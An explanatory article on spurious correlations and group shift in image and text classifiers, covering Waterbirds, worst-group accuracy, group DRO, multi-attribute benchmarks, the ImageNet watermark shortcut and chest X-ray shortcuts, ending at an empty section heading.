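# Group shift and multiple spurious correlations in classification datasets

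## What are spurious correlations, groups and group shift?

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as "waterbird" or "landbird" to a photograph. It learns from training examples, which are inputs with their labels attached, and it can use any property of those inputs that helps predict the label. A spurious correlation is an association in the training data between the label and a property that accompanies the label without determining it. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes neural networks for recognising pneumonia that relied on metal tokens in chest X-rays from different hospitals instead of on signs of the disease. Such a network can score well as long as the tokens remain associated with the diagnosis. Group shift is a change in how often each combination of label and property occurs, and it is the usual reason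 such an association stops holding.

### Waterbirds

Much of the field's vocabulary is easiest to learn from one small dataset, Waterbirds. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built it from two older collections. They cut birds out of the photographs in CUB, a collection that comes with species names and pixel outlines, and pasted them onto landscapes from a collection called Places. Seabirds and waterfowl (gulls, pelicans, mallards and so on) received the label "waterbird" and all other species the label "landbird". The water backgrounds show ocean or natural lakes, the land backgrounds bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set 95% of the birds of each class stand on their usual background and 5% on the other one. In the test set each class is split evenly between the two. *ExMap* (2024) lists the counts:

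| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 |

The bird is the core feature, the part of the input that determines the label. The background is a spurious attribute, which correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it, so the correlation may not hold later. If a trained model uses the background to predict the label, the background is also a shortcut for that model. A group is the set of all examples with the same label and the same attribute value, so two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. Landbirds on land and waterbirds on water are aligned examples, and the remaining 240 training images are conflicting examples. A subgroup, by contrast, is a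 part of the population that can be identified without knowing the label, such as all pictures containing a forest or all patients of one hospital.

*UNMASK* (2026), a paper on text classifiers, defines a label $y$ and an attribute value $a$ as a spurious pair if $P(y \mid a) \neq P(y)$ in the training data. Waterbirds make up 23% of the training images, but 85% of the images with water and under 2% of those with land, so the background easily meets this definition. Webbed feet would meet it too, because it covers every attribute that predicts the label. Someone who knows about birds still has to decide which of those attributes are spurious. The paper also distinguishes the set of correlated attributes from the subset that the trained model uses, which is the difference between a spurious attribute and a shortcut.

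### What ordinary training does with the background

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the model parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

The loss $\ell$ grows as the prediction gets worse. Every example counts equally, so each group counts in proportion to its size. If a model's error rate on waterbirds on land rises by ten percentage points, its average error over the training set rises by only about 0.1 percentage points. Ye and colleagues add that a model trained this way will favour the spurious attribute when it is easier to learn than the features that define the class. For example, a background of open water is probably easier to recognise than the shape of a grebe.

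A model that uses only the background, predicting "waterbird" for water and "landbird" for land, gets 3,498 + 1,057 of the 4,795 training images right (95.0%). On the test set it gets 2,255 + 642 of 5,794 right (exactly 50%). On both sets, the same model is right on every aligned example and wrong on every conflicting one. Its accuracy is 50% whenever each class is split evenly between the backgrounds, even if the four groups differ in size.

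Average accuracy on data that resemble the training set therefore hides the failure. The usual remedy is to report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. In the notation of *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) it is

$$\text{WGA}(\theta, D) = \min_{g}\ \text{acc}(\theta, D_g)$$

where $D_g$ is the part of the dataset $D$ that belongs to group $g$. The background-only model has a worst-group accuracy of zero. The measure is useful because accuracy on any mix of the groups is a weighted average of the group accuracies, and a weighted average cannot fall below its smallest term. Leaving sampling error aside, a model with 90% worst-group accuracy will be at least 90% accurate however common each group becomes. It is still a single number, and it leaves out precision and calibration.

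Real networks use both the bird and the background. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on Waterbirds until it fitted the training set almost perfectly. Its average test accuracy was 97.3% and its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. The average could stay so high because they weighted each group by its share of the training set. A network that ignored the birds would have scored zero on its worst group, so this one had learned a good deal about birds, but it still misclassified many pictures in which the background conflicted with the bird.

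The same pattern appeared on two datasets that were not built to show it. CelebA contains celebrity portraits, with hair colour as the label and gender as the spurious attribute. *Mind the GAP* (Rudner, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives its group shares as 44% non-blond women, 14% blond women, 41% non-blond men and 1% blond men. Ordinary training reached 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% on the worst group. MultiNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and in its training data words such as "never" and "nothing" are correlated with contradiction. Ordinary training on MultiNLI reached 82.5% on average and 65.7% on the worst group.

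### Group shift as a change of weights

The drop from 95% to 50% has a simple formal description. Suppose that the data are a mixture of groups:

$$P(x, y) = \sum_{g} w_g\, P_g(x, y)$$

Here $P_g$ is the distribution of examples inside group $g$, and the weights $w_g$ are the group shares, which are nonnegative and sum to one. Under group shift, the weights change from $w_g$ in training to $w'_g$ in use, while every $P_g$ stays the same. For example, waterbirds on land may become more common without any change in how they look. Sagawa and colleagues use this definition, as do Rudner and colleagues, who call it "subpopulation shift". Cheng, Maity and colleagues (2025), in *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift*, treat the two names as synonyms.

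For a fixed model with error rate $R_g$ on group $g$, the change in average error follows directly:

$$R' - R = \sum_g (w'_g - w_g)\, R_g$$

According to *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026), the effect of group shift on a model's average error depends on how much the group proportions change, how much error differs between groups, and whether the proportions shift towards groups with high error. The background-only model has the largest possible difference between groups, with an error of 0 on aligned groups and 1 on conflicting ones. If the conflicting share rises from 5% to 50%, its average error rises by 45 percentage points. If the conflicting share falls to zero, so does its average error. A model with equal error in every group would have the same average error in both cases.

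Group shift can also change the best answer for a given picture, even though the groups themselves stay fixed. Suppose a blurred photograph of a bird in a forest is ten times as likely among waterbirds on land as among landbirds on land. Bayes' rule multiplies this ratio by the ratio of the group weights. In the training set that is 56 to 3,498, so the odds of "waterbird" are 10 × 56/3,498, or about 0.16 to 1, a probability of 14%. With equal weights the odds are 10 to 1, a probability of 91%. The answer that minimises average error is therefore "landbird" on the training distribution but "waterbird" after the shift. So reliance on the background is not always a defect of the optimiser or the network, because for unclear pictures it can lower the average training error. The group weights don't affect the answer when the photograph is sharp enough to identify the bird.

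Published definitions differ on this point. In *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) call a change in group sizes "group selection bias" and require the probability of the label given the input to stay the same. Cheng and colleagues let that probability change and require only that the appearance of examples with a given label and attribute value stay the same. The stricter condition fits sharp photographs, while the looser one also covers blurred photographs and matches the mixture above.

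Assuming that each $P_g$ stays fixed rules out changes within a group. If the land backgrounds in the test set were deserts instead of forests, waterbirds on land would look different, and changing the group weights could not describe this. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) extends the standard training method to allow some change within groups. A larger change of this kind is called domain shift. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) gives the example of Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides with training images from three hospitals and test images from a fourth.

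### One correlation is one kind of group shift

A spurious correlation is a pattern in one distribution, the training data, while group shift is a difference between two distributions. People often use the terms interchangeably, but either can occur without the other. If the conflicting share stays at 5%, the correlation persists without any group shift, and the background-only model keeps scoring 95%. If a photographer's archive has equal numbers of cats and dogs indoors and outdoors, and later pictures are mostly outdoors, the group weights have shifted without any correlation between animal and setting. Liu and colleagues remark that spurious correlations can generally be regarded as arising from group selection bias. This fairly describes how a correlation causes trouble, since the damage appears when the weights change.

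The four group weights in Waterbirds add up to one, so three numbers determine them: the share of waterbirds, the share of water backgrounds, and the strength of the link between the two. From the training set to the test set, the link disappears and the share of water backgrounds rises from 26% to 50%, while the share of waterbirds hardly changes. Even Waterbirds therefore doesn't quite fit the textbook account of spurious correlation, in which only the link changes. Each further attribute multiplies the number of groups, so datasets with several spurious attributes can shift in many more ways.

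Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, sorted these possibilities into four basic types. They treat an input $x$ as a core feature $x_{\text{core}}$ together with attributes $a$, and use Bayes' rule to split the probability of a label into three factors:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y)$$

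The left factor measures how strongly the core feature indicates the label, and Yang and colleagues assume it is stable between training and use. The middle factor reflects any bias in the attributes, and $P(y)$ reflects any bias in the classes. In each of their four types, the training data distort these last two terms in a different way.

| Type | Condition in the training data | Example with birds | Effect on the classifier |
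|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | The attribute is much more common with one label than it is overall | Most waterbirds are on water, most landbirds on land | Too much confidence in that label whenever the attribute is present |
| Attribute imbalance | One attribute value is much rarer than another, whatever the label | Nine tenths of both kinds of bird are in forests | Less confidence on examples with the rare value |
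| Class imbalance | One label is much rarer than another | Three landbirds for every waterbird | A preference for the common label |
| Attribute generalisation | An attribute value, or its combination with a label, never occurs, though it does in use | No waterbird on land at all | Nothing in the data constrains the answer |

The types can occur together. Yang and colleagues classify Waterbirds as having the first three. They measure the strength of a spurious correlation by the mutual information between label and attribute, scaled so that 0 means the two are independent and 1 means each determines the other. The Waterbirds training counts give a value of about 0.67.

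Attribute generalisation is the hardest of the four, because a group with a training weight of zero has no examples for a method to learn from. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) tested this by training on Waterbirds with and without the two conflicting groups. Group DRO, described below, had a worst-group accuracy of 82.2% with them and 27.6% without. When they are removed, every waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land, so bird and background predict the label equally well, and a method cannot determine from the labels alone which of them matters.

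How much existing methods help also depends on the type of shift. Yang and colleagues compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets, training over 10,000 models. When the attributes were unlabelled, the methods consistently improved worst-group accuracy over ordinary training for spurious correlation and class imbalance, but they helped little with attribute imbalance and not at all with attribute generalisation. Progress on Waterbirds is therefore weak evidence of progress on group shift in general.

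### Group DRO

If the future weights are unknown, one can train for the worst case. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) fixes a set of distributions that might occur in use and minimises the highest expected loss over that set. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu et al., 2016) showed that a natural choice of set, in which the weight of each example can change separately within an overall budget, fails for classification. The worst case in this set shifts weight onto whichever examples the classifier gets wrong. As long as the worst-case error is below 100%, it rises and falls with the ordinary error, so minimising one also minimises the other. Hu and colleagues concluded that the set needs structure, so that examples gain or lose weight together.

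Topics were the structure in Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*. A language model might train on a mixture of news and restaurant reviews and then meet only reviews. They let the topic shares vary, up to a limit on how much any topic could grow, and kept the distribution of sentences within each topic fixed. Sagawa and colleagues then applied the idea to groups made of a label and a spurious attribute, and allowed any mixture of them at all. The result is group DRO:

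$$\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y)\big]$$

Taking the maximum over single groups is enough, even though the set contains every mixture of them. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it cannot exceed the loss on the worst group. Worst-group accuracy is a lower bound for the same reason.

A maximum over groups is awkward to optimise directly, since the worst group may change from one step to the next. Sagawa and colleagues keep a second set of weights $q_g$, one for each group, which follow the losses during training. Each step of the algorithm goes as follows:

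1. Pick a group $g$ at random, with the same chance for every group, and draw an example from it.
2. Compute the loss $\ell$ of the current model on that example.
3. Multiply $q_g$ by $\exp(\eta_q \ell)$, where $\eta_q$ is a step size.
4. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
5. Move the parameters $\theta$ down the gradient of the loss, by an amount proportional to the new $q_g$.

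If the four group weights start at 0.25 and the sampled example is a waterbird on land with a loss of 1.2, a step size of 1 (chosen here to make the change easy to see) multiplies that group's weight by 3.3. After rescaling, its weight is 0.53 and the others are 0.16 each. A later landbird on land with a loss of 0.05 would raise its group's weight by only 5% before rescaling. Groups whose loss stays high gain weight, the model improves on them, and their weight stops growing relative to the rest. Oren and colleagues had used a more abrupt rule that, at each round, gave the topics with the worst average loss as much weight as the limit allowed. Sagawa and colleagues found that rule unstable in some settings. They proved that, for convex losses, the gradual rule converges with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps. The method needs a group label for every training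 example, but none at test time.

Group DRO reached 84.6% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds when trained with a strong penalty on large parameters, compared with 21.3% for ordinary training with the same penalty. Without a constraint like this, group DRO did no better than ordinary training, because the network could memorise the small groups.

These scores are out of date, and they were never very stable. For ordinary training on Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 60.0% in one experiment and 6.7% in another, where they stopped after a single pass through the data. Yang and colleagues report 69.1%. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026), which uses Waterbirds and CelebA, the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training ranges from 20% to 84% across settings. Larger pretrained networks have since raised the best scores. *$A^2$*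 (2026) reports 94.9% on the worst group of Waterbirds for a network with 1.1 billion parameters that is given only the central part of each image. Some of that gain comes from how the dataset was made, since its birds tend to be in the middle of the image and a central crop removes much of the background.

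## How can subgroups carry different spurious correlations?

In Waterbirds, only one attribute is spuriously correlated with the label, and the correlation is equally strong for both kinds of bird. Few real datasets are that simple. Several attributes may correlate with the label at once, or an attribute may correlate with only one class out of a thousand. A correlation may also be strong among one hospital's patients and weak or even reversed among another's. These situations leave different groups with too few examples, so a method that helps in one may not help in another.

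### Two attributes throughout the data

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built a dataset called UrbanCars in which two attributes, the background and an added object, are correlated with the label. The task is to classify each car as an urban type, such as a sedan or hatchback, or a country type, such as a pickup truck or van. Each image shows a car in the centre and a smaller object to its right, both pasted onto a photograph of a scene. The cars come from Stanford Cars, the scenes from Places (which also supplied the Waterbirds backgrounds) and the objects from LVIS, a collection of photographs with outlined objects. Urban scenes include alleys, crosswalks and petrol stations, and country scenes are forest, field and desert roads. Urban objects include fire hydrants, stop signs and parking meters, and country objects are cows, horses and sheep. The team discarded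 any scene in which a detection program found a person, a car or one of these objects, so that the pasted car and object would be the only ones in the picture.

For either type of car, the background $b$ agrees with the label $y$ in 95% of training images, and so does the object $c$. Given the type of car, the two are independent:

$$P(b, c \mid y) = P(b \mid y)\, P(c \mid y)$$

The shares follow by multiplication. The training set has 8,000 images, 4,000 for each type of car.

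| Background | Object | Calculation | Share | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | Agrees | 0.95 × 0.95 | 90.25% | 7,220 |
| Conflicts | Agrees | 0.05 × 0.95 | 4.75% | 380 |
| Agrees | Conflicts | 0.95 × 0.05 | 4.75% | 380 |
| Conflicts | Conflicts | 0.05 × 0.05 | 0.25% | 20 |

Each row contains two groups, one for each type of car, for eight groups in all. The two smallest groups have ten images each. In the test set, the correlations are absent and all eight groups are equally common.

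Background and object are independent only within each type of car. Across the whole training set, they match each other in 90.5% of images (90.25% + 0.25%), because both usually match the car. Few images could therefore help a model learn to tell the two cues apart.

Average accuracy also makes it hard to tell whether a model uses one of these attributes or both. A classifier that uses only the background gets 95% of the training images right. One that uses background and object, and guesses when they disagree, gets 90.25% plus half of 9.5%, which is also 95%. The second attribute does change how confident the classifier can be. When both attributes are urban, the probability of an urban car is 0.9025/(0.9025 + 0.0025), or 99.7%, and when they disagree it is 50%. Predicting these probabilities lowers the average logarithmic loss to 0.083, from 0.199 with the background alone. Ordinary training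 minimises loss, so it rewards using both attributes even though the second doesn't improve accuracy. The network that Li and colleagues trained in the ordinary way relied on both.

In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) trains on UrbanCars and on pictures of cats and dogs that carry four artificial attributes: a patch in the corner, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each attribute agrees with the label 95% of the time. With two labels and four two-valued attributes, the cat and dog dataset has 32 groups. If the attributes are independent given the label, all four agree with it in 81.5% of images and all four conflict with it in 0.05⁴, or about six images in a million. The expected number of images with all four conflicting is therefore 0.05 among the 8,000 training images, so the training set almost certainly contains none.

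### Sets of classes that exchange backgrounds

In UrbanCars, each background value belongs to one label. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon et al., 2023) considers what happens when several classes share several backgrounds. In its example, two pairs of animal species spend the summer in two different regions, one pair in each, where someone photographs them for a training set. In winter the pairs swap regions. Each species still shares its background with the other member of its pair, but that background is now one where the training data showed only the other pair.

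Formally, Lynch and colleagues split the classes into two sets $\mathcal{C}_1, \mathcal{C}_2$ and the backgrounds into two sets $\mathcal{S}_1, \mathcal{S}_2$. Membership in matching sets has a correlation of exactly 1 in training and exactly −1 at test time:

$$\text{corr}_{\text{train}}\big(\mathbb{1}(S \in \mathcal{S}_j),\, \mathbb{1}(C \in \mathcal{C}_j)\big) = 1, \qquad \text{corr}_{\text{test}}\big(\mathbb{1}(S \in \mathcal{S}_j),\, \mathbb{1}(C \in \mathcal{C}_j)\big) = -1$$

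They call this a many-to-many spurious correlation. A one-to-one correlation, in their terms, links each class to a background of its own.

The images are synthetic. A text-to-image model, Stable Diffusion, drew dogs of four breeds from prompts that varied the coat, pose, location and time of day. A second model then wrote a caption for each picture, and Lynch and colleagues kept a picture only if important words such as "dog" appeared in its caption. The full benchmark has about 152,000 images in six versions, three with one-to-one and three with many-to-many correlations. The training data come in two parts, or environments, with different backgrounds. This is the version they call many-to-many hard:

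| Breed | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | Beach | Snow | Desert or mountain |
| Dachshund | Beach | Snow | Desert or mountain |
| Labrador | Mountain | Desert | Beach or snow |
| Corgi | Mountain | Desert | Beach or snow |

A classifier that uses only the background can narrow the answer to two breeds but has to guess between them, so it gets 50% on the training data. The correlation strength between breed and background is 0.5, on the same scale that gave Waterbirds 0.67. A network that uses the background to choose the pair and the dog's shape to choose within it can reach 100% in training. It would learn to tell bulldogs from dachshunds without learning to tell bulldogs from Labradors. At test time, it would choose from the wrong pair every time and score zero.

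Real networks did better than that. An ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 with ordinary training correctly classified 58.7% of the test images in the hard version, compared with 98–99% of new images with the training backgrounds. The best of the six training methods Lynch and colleagues tried reached 68.9%, and group DRO reached 60.9%. Many-to-many correlations weren't always harder than one-to-one correlations. Ordinary training reached 83.8% in the easy many-to-many version, compared with 71.3% to 77.5% in the three one-to-one versions. Lynch and colleagues set the difficulty levels by testing ordinary training and offer no theoretical explanation for the differences.

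The exchange both reverses a correlation and replaces every group. Four breeds and four backgrounds make sixteen groups, eight of which occur only in the training set and the other eight only in the test set. Spawrious therefore tests attribute generalisation as much as resistance to a spurious correlation.

### An attribute that accompanies a single class

In ImageNet, the standard dataset for training image classifiers, many training images in the "carton" class have a Chinese watermark across the middle that names a carton factory or someone to contact there. Li and colleagues noticed this when they looked at which parts of an image a ResNet-50 relied on. The carton images in the validation set have no such watermark, and the network classified 48% of them correctly, compared with 76% of images across all 1,000 classes.

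The watermark helps predict the label mainly when it is present. Suppose 40% of carton images had a watermark and no other images did. A watermark would then identify an image as a carton, while its absence would lower the probability of "carton" only from 0.10% to 0.06%. In Waterbirds, by contrast, each background is associated with one of the classes, so the attribute affects every prediction. The watermark has no effect on most training images, and one class in a thousand has little effect on average accuracy, so a shortcut like this can easily go unnoticed.

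To measure it, Li and colleagues put a half-transparent watermark on every validation image and called the result ImageNet-W. If a model treats the watermark as a sign of a carton, it should improve on cartons and get worse overall. All 19 models in their main comparison did so. On average they lost 10.7 percentage points over all classes and gained 26.7 on cartons. A selection shows how widely the effect varies:

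| Model | Accuracy without watermark | Change over all classes (points) | Change on cartons (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet only | 76.1% | −26.7 | +40 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet with altered textures | 60.1% | −17.3 | +52 |
| Large vision transformer, ImageNet only | 79.6% | −6.2 | +34 |
| Huge vision transformer, self-supervised on ImageNet, then fine-tuned | 86.9% | −3.5 | +30 |
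| Large CLIP model, original web data | 76.5% | −4.4 | +12 |
| Huge CLIP model, two billion web images | 77.9% | −3.6 | +16 |

CLIP models are trained to match images with captions. The two tested were never trained on ImageNet labels, yet both classified cartons more accurately when a watermark was present. Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in LAION, the web dataset used to train one of them, which suggests that the correlation exists across the web and that any image dataset collected there will contain it.

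The direction of the effect is better established than its size. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so a 12-point gain on cartons is six more images classified correctly. A watermark also hides part of the object, which would lower accuracy without any shortcut. The gain on cartons is more convincing evidence, since hiding part of a box should not make it easier to recognise. For the ResNet-50, the average probability of "carton" rose by 7.6 points while accuracy fell by 26.7, so most of the lost accuracy went to other classes. The size of the effect also depends on the text: the same network lost 6.1 points overall and gained 22 on cartons with the Chinese characters for one to six, and lost 6.4 and gained 8 with the English word "shortcut". Li and colleagues chose the wording for ImageNet-W partly because it had a larger effect.

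### Several shortcuts in pretrained models

More pretraining data weakened the watermark shortcut but did not always weaken others. Li and colleagues also measured how much accuracy a model loses when an object appears on a background from a random class instead of its own. A vision transformer trained only on ImageNet lost 5.4 points. The same architecture, pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram images with only a final layer trained on ImageNet, lost 10.4 points, even though the gain on watermarked cartons fell from 26 to 18. Fine-tuning the whole pretrained network reduced the background loss to 4.4 points. A pretrained model's reliance on a given cue therefore depends on the last stage of training as well as on the data.

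These measurements treat each cue separately, but *MiMu* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested two together. Transformers were trained on versions of ImageNet-9, a set of nine broad classes, that showed objects alone, objects with backgrounds, objects with watermarks, or objects with both. They were tested on objects with random backgrounds and watermarks. Training with backgrounds lowered accuracy more than training with watermarks, and training with both usually gave an accuracy between the two. In this experiment, the watermarks seem to have somewhat reduced the models' reliance on backgrounds instead of adding to the harm.

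Some of the cues researchers have studied since then are invisible to people. Camera model, focal length, sharpening and JPEG compression all leave traces in an image's pixels. According to *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026), models trained with labels or other information about content use these traces when the traces are correlated with the label, and become more sensitive to them as the correlation gets stronger. Benchmarks built from backgrounds and pasted objects do not test for this.

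The way a model was pretrained also affects which cues it picks up. *SwordBench* (2026) repeats the watermark test on ten ImageNet classes with overlaid words such as "church". It tests CLIP and SigLIP, which were trained on captioned images, and DINOv2, which was trained on images alone. DINOv2 behaved differently, and the paper hypothesises that this is because a model trained without text has not learned to attend to written hints. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) suppresses one kind of feature at a time and measures the loss in accuracy. Networks trained from scratch on ordinary photographs depended more on colour and texture than networks first trained on ImageNet. Pretraining also shifted reliance somewhat towards shape for satellite and aerial images, but changed little for medical images. Colour and texture can be core features in some tasks, so this kind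 of measurement shows which features a model uses but not whether using them is a mistake.

Two studies examine how context affects CLIP. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) measured how strongly pairs of concepts are associated in the pretraining data. The stronger the association, the more accurate CLIP was on images combining the two concepts, and the same was true of larger multimodal models that use CLIP to process images. This fits the idea that a web-scale dataset contains very many weak spurious correlations, one for each pair of things that people tend to photograph or describe together. However, the test images came from an image generator, which may draw unusual combinations badly, and this could also lower accuracy. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) tested how much 18 CLIP variants depend on backgrounds, using a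 dataset that varies several visual factors in a controlled way. It argues that a drop in accuracy alone is a poor measure of this dependence, because confusion between similar classes can also lower accuracy.

SpuriVerse is the broadest test of large vision-language models, which give written answers to questions about images. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) started from 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and then human annotators picked out the errors that a spurious cue could explain, such as judging the weather to be rainy because someone holds an umbrella in the sunshine. For each error, an image generator made ten pictures with the cue and ten without. The researchers kept a case if the cue lowered accuracy by at least 30 percentage points in any of three models, which left 124 distinct correlations. On the original images of these cases,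 all 15 models tested scored below the 40.7% expected from guessing. On the generated images with the cue, the best model, o4-mini, reached 51.5%, compared with 82.0% on randomly drawn questions from the same sources.

These scores are low partly because the cases were chosen from GPT-4o's errors, which affects GPT-4o's own score most. The selection cannot explain all of the low scores, because models not used in it, including o3 and o4-mini, also did much worse on these cases than on ordinary questions. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. The benchmark shows that a single pretrained model can have many different weaknesses of this kind, but it presents the cues one at a time, so it provides little evidence about how they combine.

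### A stronger association in one subgroup

The correlations in the examples so far differ between attributes or classes, but they can also differ between subgroups of the population. The clearest real case began as a fairness question about why classifiers that diagnose disease from chest X-rays often work better for one sex than for the other.

Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, tested two explanations for the performance gap between men and women in two public datasets, NIH and CheXpert. The first was that the data include slightly more men, so they trained networks on men only, on women only and on an equal mix. For pneumothorax, a collapse of the lung caused by air in the chest, the networks did better on men in NIH whatever the training mix, but better on women in CheXpert. The second explanation was that breast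 tissue makes the lungs harder to see, but the gap remained when they cropped away the lower two fifths of each image. Anatomy is also unlikely to explain a gap that changes direction between datasets. When they trained on one dataset and tested on the other, a large gap appeared only when they tested on NIH, no matter where the training data came from. They concluded that something specific to each dataset was responsible, but could not say what.

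In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) found a likely answer by looking for groups of patients on which a network did especially badly. They clustered images by the network's internal representations, then compared the clusters where its predictions were best and worst. These clusters differed in how many patients had a chest drain, a tube that lets air or fluid out of the chest. Drains are the standard treatment for pneumothorax, so a patient who has one has often already been diagnosed. The network gave higher probabilities of pneumothorax to images with drains, whether or not the patient had the condition.

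The use of drains differed between the sexes, and in a different way in each collection:

| Collection and patients | Men with a drain | Women with a drain |
|---|---|---|
| NIH, with pneumothorax | 49.5% | 42.8% |
| CheXpert, with pneumothorax | 50.5% | 50.2% |
| CheXpert, without pneumothorax | 23.0% | 14.7% |

In CheXpert, a drain multiplies the odds of pneumothorax by 50.5/23.0, or 2.2, for men and by 50.2/14.7, or 3.4, for women, so it is stronger evidence of pneumothorax in women. A network that relies on drains will therefore raise more false alarms among men, which is consistent with the better results on women in CheXpert. In the NIH data, a larger share of men than women with pneumothorax have a drain, so such a network will detect a larger share of the cases in men, and results there were better on men. Drains can explain why the gap changed direction, but Olesen and colleagues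 had no drain labels for NIH patients without pneumothorax, so they could not compare the strength of the association there.

They tested the explanation on CheXpert by comparing two test sets, one with the natural shares of drains and one with equal shares for men and women. They measured AUROC, the probability that the network gives a random patient with the disease a higher score than a random patient without it. The difference between the sexes was significant with natural shares (p < 0.001) but not with equal shares (p > 0.1). A smaller difference could remain, since the comparison used only ten resampled splits of the data. Clusters also differed in which other diseases the patients had, and non-experts supplied some of the drain labels. Still, changing only the shares of drains removed most of a gap that had remained after balanced training and cropping.

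In the same search, Olesen and colleagues found a second possible shortcut, for atelectasis, in which part of the lung loses its air. They labelled 100 images from each of four clusters for ECG wires, the leads of a heart monitor. Among patients without atelectasis, 95% of the images in the worst cluster had wires, against 10% in the best. Among patients with it, 50% of the images in the worst cluster had wires, against 99% in the best. A network that treats wires as a sign of atelectasis would produce this pattern of errors. Because the counts are by cluster and not by sex, it is only a hypothesis that wires also explain the gap between men and women.

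*Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) bases a controlled experiment on this finding. In the experiment, the attribute agrees with the label in 95% of cases in one subgroup and 80% in the other. A dataset description that gave only the pooled agreement, 87.5%, would hide this difference. It would also mislead a fairness analyst, because the performance gap is between men and women but the network relies on the drains rather than on sex. Training on equal numbers of men and women does not change how strongly drains correlate with the label within each sex.

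### Correlations that arise from pooling data

Combining two datasets can also create a correlation that exists in neither of them. Suppose one hospital treats many patients with a disease and another treats few. Knowing which hospital an image came from doesn't help with diagnosis within either hospital's data, but it does help predict the disease in the combined data.

*When More is Less* (Compton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies this with four public chest X-ray collections: MIMIC, CheXpert, NIH and PadChest. The share of patients with a given disease differs greatly among them. Pneumothorax, for example, appears in 9.25% of the 192,000 CheXpert images and 0.31% of the 100,000 PadChest images. In the two collections combined, about 98% of the pneumothorax cases come from CheXpert, and a CheXpert image is thirty times as likely to show the disease as a PadChest image.

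They trained one network on one hospital's data and another on the same data plus a second hospital's, then tested both networks on data from both hospitals. They divided the test data into four groups, with and without the disease at each hospital, and compared the two networks' worst-group accuracy. Four base hospitals, three possible additions for each and nine labels make 108 comparisons, each with three random seeds. Although the second network had trained on data from both test hospitals, its worst-group accuracy was lower in 47 of the 108 comparisons (43%).

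To test whether the hospital shortcut was responsible, Compton and colleagues divided the test groups according to what the shortcut would predict. If hospital A has more disease, the shortcut is right about patients with the disease at A and patients without it at B, and wrong about the rest. A network that starts using the shortcut should improve on the first set of patients and get worse on the second. That happened in 37 of the 47 cases. This check is important because added data could also do harm without the shortcut. Data from a hospital with little disease lowers the overall share of disease in the training set, which can make a network less likely to diagnose it at any hospital. The pattern in the 37 cases points to the hospital shortcut, though some of the other ten may have a different cause.

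Adding data from another hospital also had benefits, and whether they outweighed the harm depended on the disease. It almost always improved worst-group accuracy for an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) but rarely did for pneumonia. Cardiomegaly improved despite a large potential for a shortcut, as it is nearly seven times as common in MIMIC as in NIH. Compton and colleagues suggest that an enlarged heart is easier to recognise, so the network has less to gain from identifying the hospital. When they shrank the combined dataset to the size of the original one, the share of comparisons with a worse result rose from 43% to 51%, so part of the benefit came from having more images.

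Networks can identify the hospital an image came from using very little of the image. Given only the central 8 by 8 pixels, a network distinguished MIMIC and CheXpert from NIH and PadChest with 99.6% accuracy, and identified the correct dataset among the four in 73% of cases. A linear classifier also separated the hospitals almost perfectly using the internal representations of networks trained only to diagnose disease, even for hospitals not used in training. Someone looking for an obvious marker, such as a label in the corner, would have missed most of this signal.

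The obvious way to remove the correlation between hospital and disease is to discard images without the disease from the hospital where it is rarer, until the disease is equally common at both. Of the 47 comparisons where pooling had done harm, this gave a better result than pooling alone in 45, but only 33 of those 45 also beat the network trained on a single hospital. Of the 61 comparisons where pooling had helped, discarding images worsened the result in 26, probably because it left less data.

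### An association that reverses between subgroups

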